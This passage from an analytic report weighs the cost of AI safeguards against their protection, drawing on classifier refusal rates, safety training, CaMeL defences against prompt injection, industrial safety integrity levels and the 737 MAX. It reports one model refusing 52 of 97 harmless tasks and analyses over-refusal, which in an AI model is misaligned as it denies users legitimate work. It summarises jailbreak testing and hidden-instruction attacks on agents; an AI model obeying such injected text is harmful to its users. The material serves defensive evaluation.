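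The announcement also reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. In the table, the older design's refusal rate is only 0.073 percent, which makes the fall about 32 percent. The 32 percent figure is probably the better measure of the improvement, because both of its rates come from the same study. The 0.38 was an increase measured on a sample of conversations in the earlier study, with different classifiers. The 0.05 is the share of all requests that the final version flagged during a month of real traffic, and some of those requests may have been harmful. The final version also refuses more often than the two intermediate ones, so the last step in the redesign increased refusals of harmless requests in exchange for less computation and apparently better protection.

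The evidence for better protection is limited. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The final version is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate how much harder.

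Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the final version. In the intermediate version, whose first check was a small language model, they found none that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### How safety training affects reasoning

Unlike classifiers, safety training changes the model itself and can damage unrelated skills. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained three such models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, used a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, used long reasoning.

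Safety training with DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful questions that s1.1-32B answered harmfully from 60.4 to 0.8 percent. It also cut the model's average score on three maths and science tests from 63.4 to 32.5. The underlying model had scored 40.8 before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal removed more than the entire gain from that training. SafeChain lowered the average score by only 7.1 points but left harmful answers at 30.8 percent.

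The losses varied even between models built on the same base model. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by one point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO32B's score fell by eight points, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own output.

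Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off looked unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results contradicted the SafeChain paper, which had reported that its dataset could even improve reasoning on some tests.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the capability loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of it to training on every word of an example answer when only a few words determine whether the model complies or refuses. It proposes correcting the model on its own answers. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* instead restricts each training step to changes that should, to a first approximation, preserve general performance.

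The earlier remedies reviewed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* still left a slight loss of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal therefore seems to be the result of one crude method. A developer who finds a loss that large should try another training method before deciding which deployments must accept it.

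### CaMeL: limiting what an agent does with untrusted data

An AI agent that handles email or browses the web reads text written by strangers, who may hide instructions in it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents such instructions from changing what the agent does. It divides the work between two language models:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the meeting notes, summarise them, send the summary to Julie".
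2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It cannot send anything or add steps to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that would send private data to the wrong person.

A hidden instruction in the notes may spoil the summary, but it cannot make the agent send a second email. However, the agent can no longer change its plan in response to what it reads. If a user asks the agent to "do whatever the email says", the planning model has no steps to write down.

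*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that in CaMeL's original results, the agent completed 77 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Weaker models do much worse with it. In the tests reported in *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30 percent of harmless tasks and used 6.09 million tokens, over seven times as many as the undefended agent. The planning model has to write a program that handles data it has never seen, which weak models often get wrong.

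Rules about where data may go can reduce capability further. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two sets of such rules on AgentDojo, using its own software instead of CaMeL. The agent completed 33.2 percent of harmless tasks under one set and 62.5 percent under the other, compared with 83.7 percent with only the benchmark's built-in defence. Researchers sometimes test CaMeL with such rules switched off, as in both of the 2026 successors described below, so the published figures may understate the capability loss in a deployment that needs them.

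Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, because one agent may pass untrusted text to another as if it were an instruction. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. On 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 for the strongest two.

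In a separate security test, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the benefit went to older models such as GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1 percent to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune, since stronger attacks have worked on every leading model that researchers have tested at scale. An operator of GPT-5.5 would therefore lose measurable performance in exchange for protection whose value can't be measured with this benchmark. That may be reasonable for an agent that can move a company's money, but it is harder to justify for one that suggests restaurants.

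The same study shows how a benchmark can exaggerate a loss. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. If so, users with ordinary tasks would see far fewer refusals.

### Converting the costs to one unit

To compare safeguards, a developer needs to express as many of these losses as possible in a common unit, and money works well for computation. Sharma and colleagues calculated their 23.7 percent from token prices. In their sample of Claude.ai traffic, the model processed an average of 19,323 input tokens per exchange and generated 607 output tokens. Anthropic then charged 3 dollars per million input tokens and 15 dollars per million output tokens for the guarded model, so an exchange cost about 6.7 cents. Running the classifiers on the same text, at 80 cents per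 million tokens, added about 1.6 cents.

A developer can convert a loss of accuracy into the extra computation needed to regain it. Suppose each doubling of computation, for instance by letting the model reason for longer, raises an agent's success rate by 4 points. An agent that loses 7 points to a safeguard then needs 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times the computation to recover them. If the safeguard also doubles the computation for each attempt, the total is about 6.7 times. The developer can compare that figure with the 1 percent for the newer classifiers.

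The method works only while extra computation keeps improving the results. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for whatever might appear there. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent kept 28 percent of the undefended agent's performance with one attempt per task and 57 percent with five. The 57 percent assumes that somebody can tell which of the five attempts succeeded. The protected agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens. If that ratio holds for each attempt, five attempts use more than nine times as many tokens as one undefended attempt. The loss in this case is best reported as "more than nine times the computation", since nobody has shown that any amount would recover all of the undefended agent's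 performance.

Blocked requests can be priced by what they cost the user. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests at 6.7 cents each, and a user whose harmless request is blocked loses $5 worth of time. With the 2025 figures, the extra computation costs about $1,590 and the 380 blocked requests cost $1,900. With the 2026 figures, the computation costs $67 and the 50 blocked requests cost $250. Blocked requests make up most of the 2026 total, so a developer who wants to reduce it further should focus on blocking fewer harmless requests. If a blocked request costs the user only 50 cents, computation is the larger cost in both years.

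The developer pays for the computation, but users lose out when requests are blocked, so a developer that looks only at its own bills will put too little effort into reducing refusals. Delay can be valued in the same way as blocked requests, by what users' time is worth. Removed functions should be listed separately, because more computation can't restore them.

### Rates per request, per session and per user

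The newer classifiers refuse 0.05 percent of requests. An agent may send 200 requests to a model during a single task. If each has an independent 0.05 percent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200, or 9.5 percent. If a single refusal stops the task, even this low rate interrupts about one in ten such tasks.

The choice of unit may also explain part of the apparent fall in refusals between the two versions of Constitutional Classifiers. The 2025 figure of 0.38 percent is a share of conversations, while the 2026 figure of 0.05 percent is a share of individual requests. If each conversation had five requests, 0.05 percent per request would be about 0.25 percent per conversation.

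Refusals are rarely independent, because the same people keep asking about the same subjects. If 1,000 users send 100 requests each and the system wrongly refuses 50 of the 100,000, the rate per request is 0.05 percent no matter who is refused. If the refusals fall at random, about 49 users are affected, nearly all of them once. If they fall evenly on five chemists, each chemist loses a tenth of their requests, while the other 99.5 percent of users never see a refusal. Rates of fallback to a weaker model, such as those for Claude Fable 5, also need to be broken down by user.

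The two patterns also call for different remedies. If refusals are spread thinly across all users, only a more accurate classifier will reduce them. If five chemists get all of them, the developer can give those five trusted access without changing the classifier.

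## Sorting systems by consequence: safety integrity levels

A developer who knows what capabilities a safeguard removes still has to decide which deployments need it. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants face a similar decision, because a more reliable shutdown system costs more to build and test and may stop production when nothing is wrong. So they grade each protective function by how much harm would follow if it failed.

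Their four-level scale comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as oil, chemicals and paper. Both cover *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), IEC 61508's order of preference is that engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective equipment, and rely on warnings to users last.

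### The four levels

A *safety function* brings a process to a safe state when something specific goes wrong. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, a controller compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts off the inflow if the pressure is too high. Each safety function has its own *safety integrity level (SIL)*, so a plant can have a SIL 1 function on one tank and a SIL 3 function on the next.

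Many safety functions do nothing for years until an upset calls on them, which engineers call a *demand*. The measure for these is the average probability that the function fails on demand. Other functions work all the time, such as a controller that keeps a burner within safe limits, and their measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC (2003) sets these ranges for the process industries:

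| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two scales roughly match when there is about one demand a year. A function that fails one time in ten and faces one demand a year allows an average of 0.1 accidents a year, or roughly 0.00001 an hour, which is the upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous use.

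The ordinary control system that runs the plant from day to day falls below the scale. A company may not assume that this system reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more unless engineers build it to the safety standard. The IEC tells companies to avoid functions at the top level, SIL 4, where they reasonably can, because that performance is hard to achieve and to maintain over a plant's life. If an analysis calls for SIL 4, the company should consider a safer process or additional layers of protection.

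### Finding the required level

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes several quantitative and qualitative methods for determining a safety integrity level, with the choice depending on the industry and the circumstances.

A *risk graph* is a decision tree based on four questions about a hazard: how bad the harm would be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could get away, and how often the hazardous event would happen without the new safety function. Depending on the answers, the team assigns a SIL, concludes that no special safety function is needed, or concludes that a single one would not be enough.

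The answers are categories such as "rare" and "frequent", so a company first has to calibrate the graph by deciding what each category means in numbers. IEC (2016) includes an example calibration and advice on graphs for environmental damage and loss of property. Neighbouring categories of demand often differ by a factor of ten, so a team that picks the wrong one can end up one level too low, with a function that may fail ten times as often as it should.

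*Layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) uses numbers from the start:

1. Estimate how often the upset occurs.
2. Multiply by the probability that each existing layer of protection fails to stop it. The result is how often the new function will have to act.
3. Divide the tolerable accident rate by that result. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the rule as h/d, where h is the tolerable rate and d is the demand rate.

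Suppose a loss of cooling overheats a reactor 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An existing relief valve fails one time in ten, so the new shutdown function will be needed 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. If the company tolerates 0.00002 accidents a year, or one in 50,000 years, the function may fail at most 0.00002 / 0.01 = 0.002 of the times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

This plant needs a lower failure probability than SIL 2 guarantees. A function that fails 0.009 of the time also qualifies as SIL 2, but here it would allow 0.00009 accidents a year, 4.5 times the tolerable rate. An engineer who buys a SIL 2 system without checking its failure probability could therefore miss the target.

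The required level also depends heavily on the estimate of how often cooling fails. If it fails three times in ten years instead of once, the allowed failure probability drops to 0.00067, which falls in SIL 3. The IEC therefore requires companies to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed when they set the level.

LOPA's multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, gives a worksheet for a fire after a distillation column bursts. If the cause is a loss of cooling water, the existing layers reduce the rate to 10⁻⁷ a year. If the cause is a failed steam control loop, the rate is ten times higher because the calculation omits one layer, presumably the control system, which can't be relied on to stop an upset it caused.

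The causes that make layers of protection fail together can be less obvious. If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. If a fifth of each layer's failures instead come from the same blocked pipe, the blockage disables both layers 2 percent of the time, and coinciding failures from other causes bring the total to about 2.7 percent. IEC asks engineers to look for such shared causes and gives the example of a deposit that plugs both the relief valves and the sensors.

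### How the test interval changes the level

A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it. Engineers find such hidden failures with *proof tests*, in which they operate the safety function and repair whatever doesn't work. The time between tests affects the probability of failure as much as the quality of the equipment does.

Call the rate of undetected dangerous failures λ and the time between tests T. Assume that the function works perfectly after each test. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the average is halfway up the line:

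average failure probability = λT / 2.

For the reactor, suppose the equipment has 0.0000004 undetected dangerous failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours.

| Time between tests | Average failure probability | Level | Accidents per year | Meets the target of 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00175 | SIL 2 | 0.0000175 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.0053 | SIL 2 | 0.000053 | No |
| 8 years | 0.014 | SIL 1 | 0.00014 | No |

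The equipment is identical in all three rows. The longest interval between tests that meets the target is 10,000 hours, so the company can run its yearly tests about seven weeks late. If it tests every eight years, the accident rate is seven times the tolerable one, even though the valve came with a SIL 2 certificate.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every test finds every failure. According to PR electronics, a maker of signal equipment, the share of failures a test can find and the equipment's time in service also matter. Suppose a yearly test finds 90 percent of failures and the equipment stays in service for 20 years without replacement. The detectable failures contribute 0.9 × 0.00175 = 0.0016. The others build up over the 20 years and contribute 0.1 × λ × 175,200 / 2 = 0.0035. The total is 0.0051, about as bad as a perfect test every three years. The formula also leaves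 out the fact that companies postpone tests and switch functions off for maintenance.

### What a higher level takes away

The company could raise the reactor's function to SIL 3 by testing it more often. The tests would have to be less than 5,000 hours (about seven months) apart, and a full test of a shutdown valve may require stopping the process.

It could also install two complete sets of equipment, either of which can shut the reactor down. If 5 percent of failures affect both sets, the failure probability falls to about 0.00009, roughly a twentieth of what it was. Shared failures account for almost all of the remaining probability, so a third set would add little. Two sets also produce about twice as many false alarms, and each false alarm stops production.

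A false alarm in the process industry is like an AI system refusing a harmless request. IEC requires a safety system's specification to state the highest rate of unnecessary shutdowns the company will allow. Anthropic's researchers set a similar limit on false positives for their classifiers.

A company can limit these losses by keeping the safety function small and separate. If one controller runs functions at several levels, the hardware and software they share must meet the highest level, unless the company can show the lower functions can't interfere with the higher ones. The ARC framework has a similar rule for groups of AI agents. Under either rule, a designer who connects a convenience feature to a critical function must build both to the critical function's standard.

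### Why software needs a different kind of evidence

The calculations so far concern parts that wear out or break at random. Software fails because it contains mistakes, and a given mistake causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur. The IEC calls this a *systematic failure*, one that engineers can remove only by changing the design or another underlying cause, such as an operating procedure. Ordinary repair usually doesn't help, and neither does adding a second copy of the software, because the copy contains the same mistake.

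Engineers can estimate how often software fails by testing it, but they need many tests. To be 95 percent confident that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 500 demands, they need about 1,500 realistic demands in a row without a failure. For SIL 4 they need about 30,000. A continuously running SIL 3 function would have to run without a failure for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years on one machine. The tests must also resemble the demands that will occur in use, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever a programmer changes the code. IEC concludes that this part of safety "cannot usually be quantified".

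The standards therefore set graded requirements for developing the software. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), engineers must show that random faults stay below a maximum probability, and must use additional methods for systematic errors in particularly dangerous situations. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new software part of IEC 61508, those methods cover the whole life of a program. The team writes down the safety requirements, designs the architecture, tests the modules separately and together, and checks every later modification. An annex guides the choice of techniques, with recommendations that become more demanding as the safety integrity level rises.

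People often confuse the two kinds of evidence because they use "SIL 3" for both. According to IEC (2026), the new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the *systematic capability* its software has achieved, a grade for how well the developers guarded against mistakes. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

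Careful development probably reduces mistakes, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate. Meeting every requirement for SIL 3 does not show that a program fails less than once in a thousand demands. Its grade describes how carefully the developers worked, which is weaker evidence than a valve's record of failures.

### Aviation's levels and what they cost

Aviation grades software in much the same way. Engineers classify what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, and the classification limits how often the failure may occur. The usual limits are once in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, once in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. The same classification sets the software's level under DO-178C, a standard the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011.

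| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's own effect on every decision |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: a smaller safety margin or more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
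| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Public figures on the cost of each level are scarce, since a company has little reason to build the same program twice to compare costs, but the requirements give a rough idea. The largest increase is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. Levels B and A together add only nine more, but the testing becomes much more demanding. For the instruction "if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle is too high, lower the nose", one test can exercise every statement, and two can exercise both outcomes. Level A requires at least four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails each time while the other two hold. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11. The higher levels also require someone other than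 the author to do more of the checking.

All of this effort depends on the first classification. If engineers underestimate the effect of a failure, they can follow every later rule correctly and still build a system that is much too weak.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard in the wrong class

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines could push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from either of the plane's two angle sensors could activate MCAS.

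Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could when it shouldn't. In normal flight, it classified this hazard as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the reasoning after two crashes. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the classification rested on three conclusions about pilots:

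- They would readily notice the movement, from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls.
- They could return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but the simulator only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating a cause. In a real plane, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also have triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A real crew would therefore have had several problems to diagnose at once, instead of the one the test pilots faced. In March 2016 Boeing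 revised MCAS to improve the plane's behaviour at low speed, tested it again in the simulator and kept the same hazard classification.

On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air plane read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same plane, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered most of these movements with the trim switches but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

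In March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The flight data suggest that the crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The motor appears to have been on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down once more.

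NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing's assessment did not adequately account for the effect of many simultaneous alerts. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed them. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers recheck such assumptions for every other type of US-certified transport aircraft.

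In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators likewise found that the assumptions followed industry guidelines but proved wrong, and that these assumptions had made it seem acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor. Aviation authorities from several countries found in a review that the documents submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

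The classification mattered because aviation rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated the hazard "catastrophic", it could not have let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing's later update added a safeguard with little loss of capability. It compares the two sensors and leaves MCAS off when they disagree.

Boeing counted the pilots' response as part of the hazard's severity, which hid how much protection depended on that response. A process engineer using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would have started with the accident that follows if nobody intervenes, then listed the pilots as a separate layer with its own failure probability. Process engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten. Listing the pilots separately would have let a reviewer ask where their failure probability came from.

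A company could make the same mistake with AI by giving a medical or industrial system a low rating because a person reviews each output. The rating then depends on how often the reviewer catches errors, including on days when several things go wrong at once. The company should measure that rate and record how much harm a missed error would cause.

### AI components in safety functions

Machine learning makes the problem of systematic failure harder. Engineers normally check a program against a specification, but a learned model learns its behaviour from data, and often nobody can write a full specification for it. ISO/IEC warns that training can overemphasise common cases and overlook "extreme, but critical, conditions", the conditions a safety function exists to handle. A model that keeps learning in use also drifts from the version engineers tested. Mature functional-safety standards don't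 cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical uses.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that describes these problems, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI components by *usage level* and *technology class*. The usage level describes what the component does. The six levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is separate from the safety function and can't affect it (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*). The technology class describes how far engineers can use existing standards to develop and review the component: fully for Class I, partly for Class II, and not at all for Class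 III.

With the two scales together, a designer can keep a component that is too hard to verify and move it to a less critical role, an option that SILs alone don't provide.

Flehmig and colleagues did this for ships that take on compressed hydrogen, which is colourless, odourless and easy to ignite. Their AI system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a measure of uncertainty. Operators can use the forecast to act before the gas becomes flammable. If it does become flammable, a conventional controller shuts the operation down automatically, whatever the AI has predicted. A wrong forecast may cause unnecessary action but can't prevent the shutdown, so the AI system is at usage level D.

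This arrangement keeps most of the AI system's usefulness, since its purpose is to avoid costly emergency shutdowns. The system cannot delay a shutdown, however confident its forecast. But the AI system and the shutdown controller use the same hydrogen sensors, so a faulty sensor could disable both. An engineer following the logic of LOPA should not count them as two independent layers. Flehmig and colleagues tested their models on data from an experimental channel, so the design has yet to be tried on a ship.

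Carmakers often can't keep AI out of the safety function, because a car must recognise pedestrians before it can brake for them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers such uses. It states that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead make its own *assurance argument*, a structured case, supported by evidence, that the vehicle's AI parts are safe enough. This approach suits a new technology, but it makes two products harder to compare than two valves with known failure rates, and it relies more on the reviewer's judgement.

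Railway standards are more cautious. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard that would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples of such uses.

The successor to TR 5469, a technical specification called ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing standards don't address safety-critical AI comprehensively, which makes such AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the first part will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The comment period for the third part, a set of examples, closed in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues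 still described the specification as a committee draft that October.

A company does not yet have a settled way to show that a learned model meets SIL 2 or SIL 3. It can surround the model with a conventional safety function of the required level, as in the hydrogen design, and accept that the function will sometimes override the model when the model is right.

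## Calculating how much capability to give up

A process engineer who picks a safety integrity level starts from an accident rate that the company has agreed to tolerate. AI developers rarely have such a figure, but they can still decide which deployments need a safeguard by comparing the harm it would prevent with the capability it would remove, provided they can express both in money.

### The break-even loss

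A developer should accept a capability loss when

p × r × L > C.

Here p is the probability that a deployment causes serious harm in a given year, r is the share of that risk the safeguard removes, and L is the size of the harm. C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including the capability loss. The left side is the harm the safeguard prevents in an average year. Dividing both sides by p × r gives the *break-even loss*, the size of harm at which the safeguard exactly pays for itself:

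break-even loss = C / (p × r).

Suppose a safeguard would cost $100,000 a year in each of a company's 1,000 AI deployments, mostly in extra computation and blocked requests. Each deployment has a 0.001 chance of causing serious harm in a year, and the safeguard removes 90 percent of that risk. The safeguard breaks even in a deployment where serious harm would cause a loss of 100,000 / (0.001 × 0.9), or about $111 million.

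In ten of the deployments, a failure would cause $1 billion of harm, and in the other 990 it would cause $1 million. The safeguard prevents an average of $900,000 of harm a year in each of the ten, which is nine times its cost, and $900 a year in each of the others.

| Where the company uses the safeguard | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 1,000 deployments | $100 million | $9.9 million | −$90.1 million |
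| In the ten high-stakes deployments | $1 million | $9 million | +$8 million |
| Nowhere | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Using the safeguard everywhere prevents about a tenth more harm than using it only in the ten highest-stakes deployments, but gives up a hundred times as much capability. On these figures, using it everywhere is also much worse than not using it at all, so a company that cannot tell which of its deployments are high-stakes would do better to leave them all unprotected.

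### How much sorting can cost

The $8 million assumes that the company finds the ten dangerous deployments at no cost and without error. Spread over 1,000 deployments, it comes to $8,000 each per year, so the company has to spend less than that on assessing each deployment. If an assessment stays valid for five years, the company can spend up to $40,000 on it.

A cheap first question leaves more of the budget for the deployments it doesn't rule out. Suppose the company spends $100 per deployment to find out whether the system controls physical equipment, and in 900 of the 1,000 deployments it clearly doesn't. The screening costs $100,000 and leaves $7.9 million, or $79,000 a year for each of the remaining 100.

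Sorting errors also reduce the gain. Each false positive wastes $99,100, which is the safeguard's cost minus the $900 of harm it prevents. About 81 false positives, or 8 percent of the routine deployments, erase the $8 million gain. A test that catches all ten dangerous deployments but also flags one routine deployment in ten therefore leaves the company worse off than if it had done nothing.

A false negative costs $800,000 a year, about as much as eight false positives. When unsure about a deployment, the company should use the safeguard if the chance that the deployment is dangerous exceeds 99,100 / (99,100 + 800,000), or 11 percent. Some deployments that are probably harmless therefore belong in the strict tier.

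### If the probability is wrong by a factor of ten

The probability of 0.001 is the least well-supported number in the example. The table shows how the result changes if the true probability is ten times higher or lower.

| Yearly probability of harm | Break-even loss | Safeguard everywhere | Safeguard in the ten only | Most the company can spend on sorting, per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
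| 0.01 | $11.1 million | −$1.1 million | +$89 million | $89,000 |
| 0.001 | $111 million | −$90.1 million | +$8 million | $8,000 |
| 0.0001 | $1.11 billion | −$99.0 million | −$0.1 million | Nothing |

The routine deployments fall below the break-even loss in every row. They would need the safeguard only if the yearly probability of harm exceeded one in nine. The ten high-stakes deployments need the safeguard in the first two rows and fall just below the break-even loss in the third.

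For those ten, installing the safeguard wastes $100,000 a year if the true probability is 0.0001, but leaving it out gives up $89 million a year if the true probability is 0.01. A company that considers the three probabilities equally likely should use their average, 0.0037, which is nearly four times the middle estimate. This uncertainty strengthens the case for the safeguard, because the average depends mostly on the highest figure.

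Varying the inputs in this way is called a sensitivity analysis. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects one especially when a company uses a cost-benefit calculation to argue against further safety measures. HSE uses the results to judge whether the company's assumptions were cautious enough.

### The British test of gross disproportion

British employers must often do more than the basic rule requires. By law, they must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists call *ALARP*, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

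A draft summary of HSE's views from the pipeline association UKOPA turns this into a formula. According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a company can reject a measure if its costs divided by its benefits exceed a *disproportion factor*. In the notation used above, the company must install the safeguard unless

C > disproportion factor × p × r × L.

HSE has no formula for the factor and expects its inspectors to judge each case. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave in 1987 at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. They use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. Courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account.

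A factor of 2 lowers the break-even loss in the example from $111 million to $56 million, and a factor of 10 lowers it to $11 million. The factor also settles the doubtful case in the last table, where the probability is 0.0001 and the safeguard costs 1.11 times the harm it prevents in each high-stakes deployment. Even with a factor of 2, the company would have to install the safeguard in those deployments. The routine deployments remain exempt even with a factor of 10, because ten times $900 is far less than $100,000.

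Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents, but regulators who apply gross disproportion may require measures whose costs substantially exceed their benefits. The journal paper *ALARP* sets out to resolve this apparent conflict. The factor by which costs may exceed benefits could serve as a margin for error in the risk estimate, or it could give extra weight to people who never agreed to the danger. If it is a margin for error, a company that has already chosen a cautiously high probability of harm would count the same caution twice by also applying a factor of 10.

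HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument in an ALARP decision, and that a company cannot use one to undermine existing standards and good practice. Under the same rule, an AI developer couldn't remove a classifier that the rest of the industry uses just because its own analysis put the classifier slightly below break-even.

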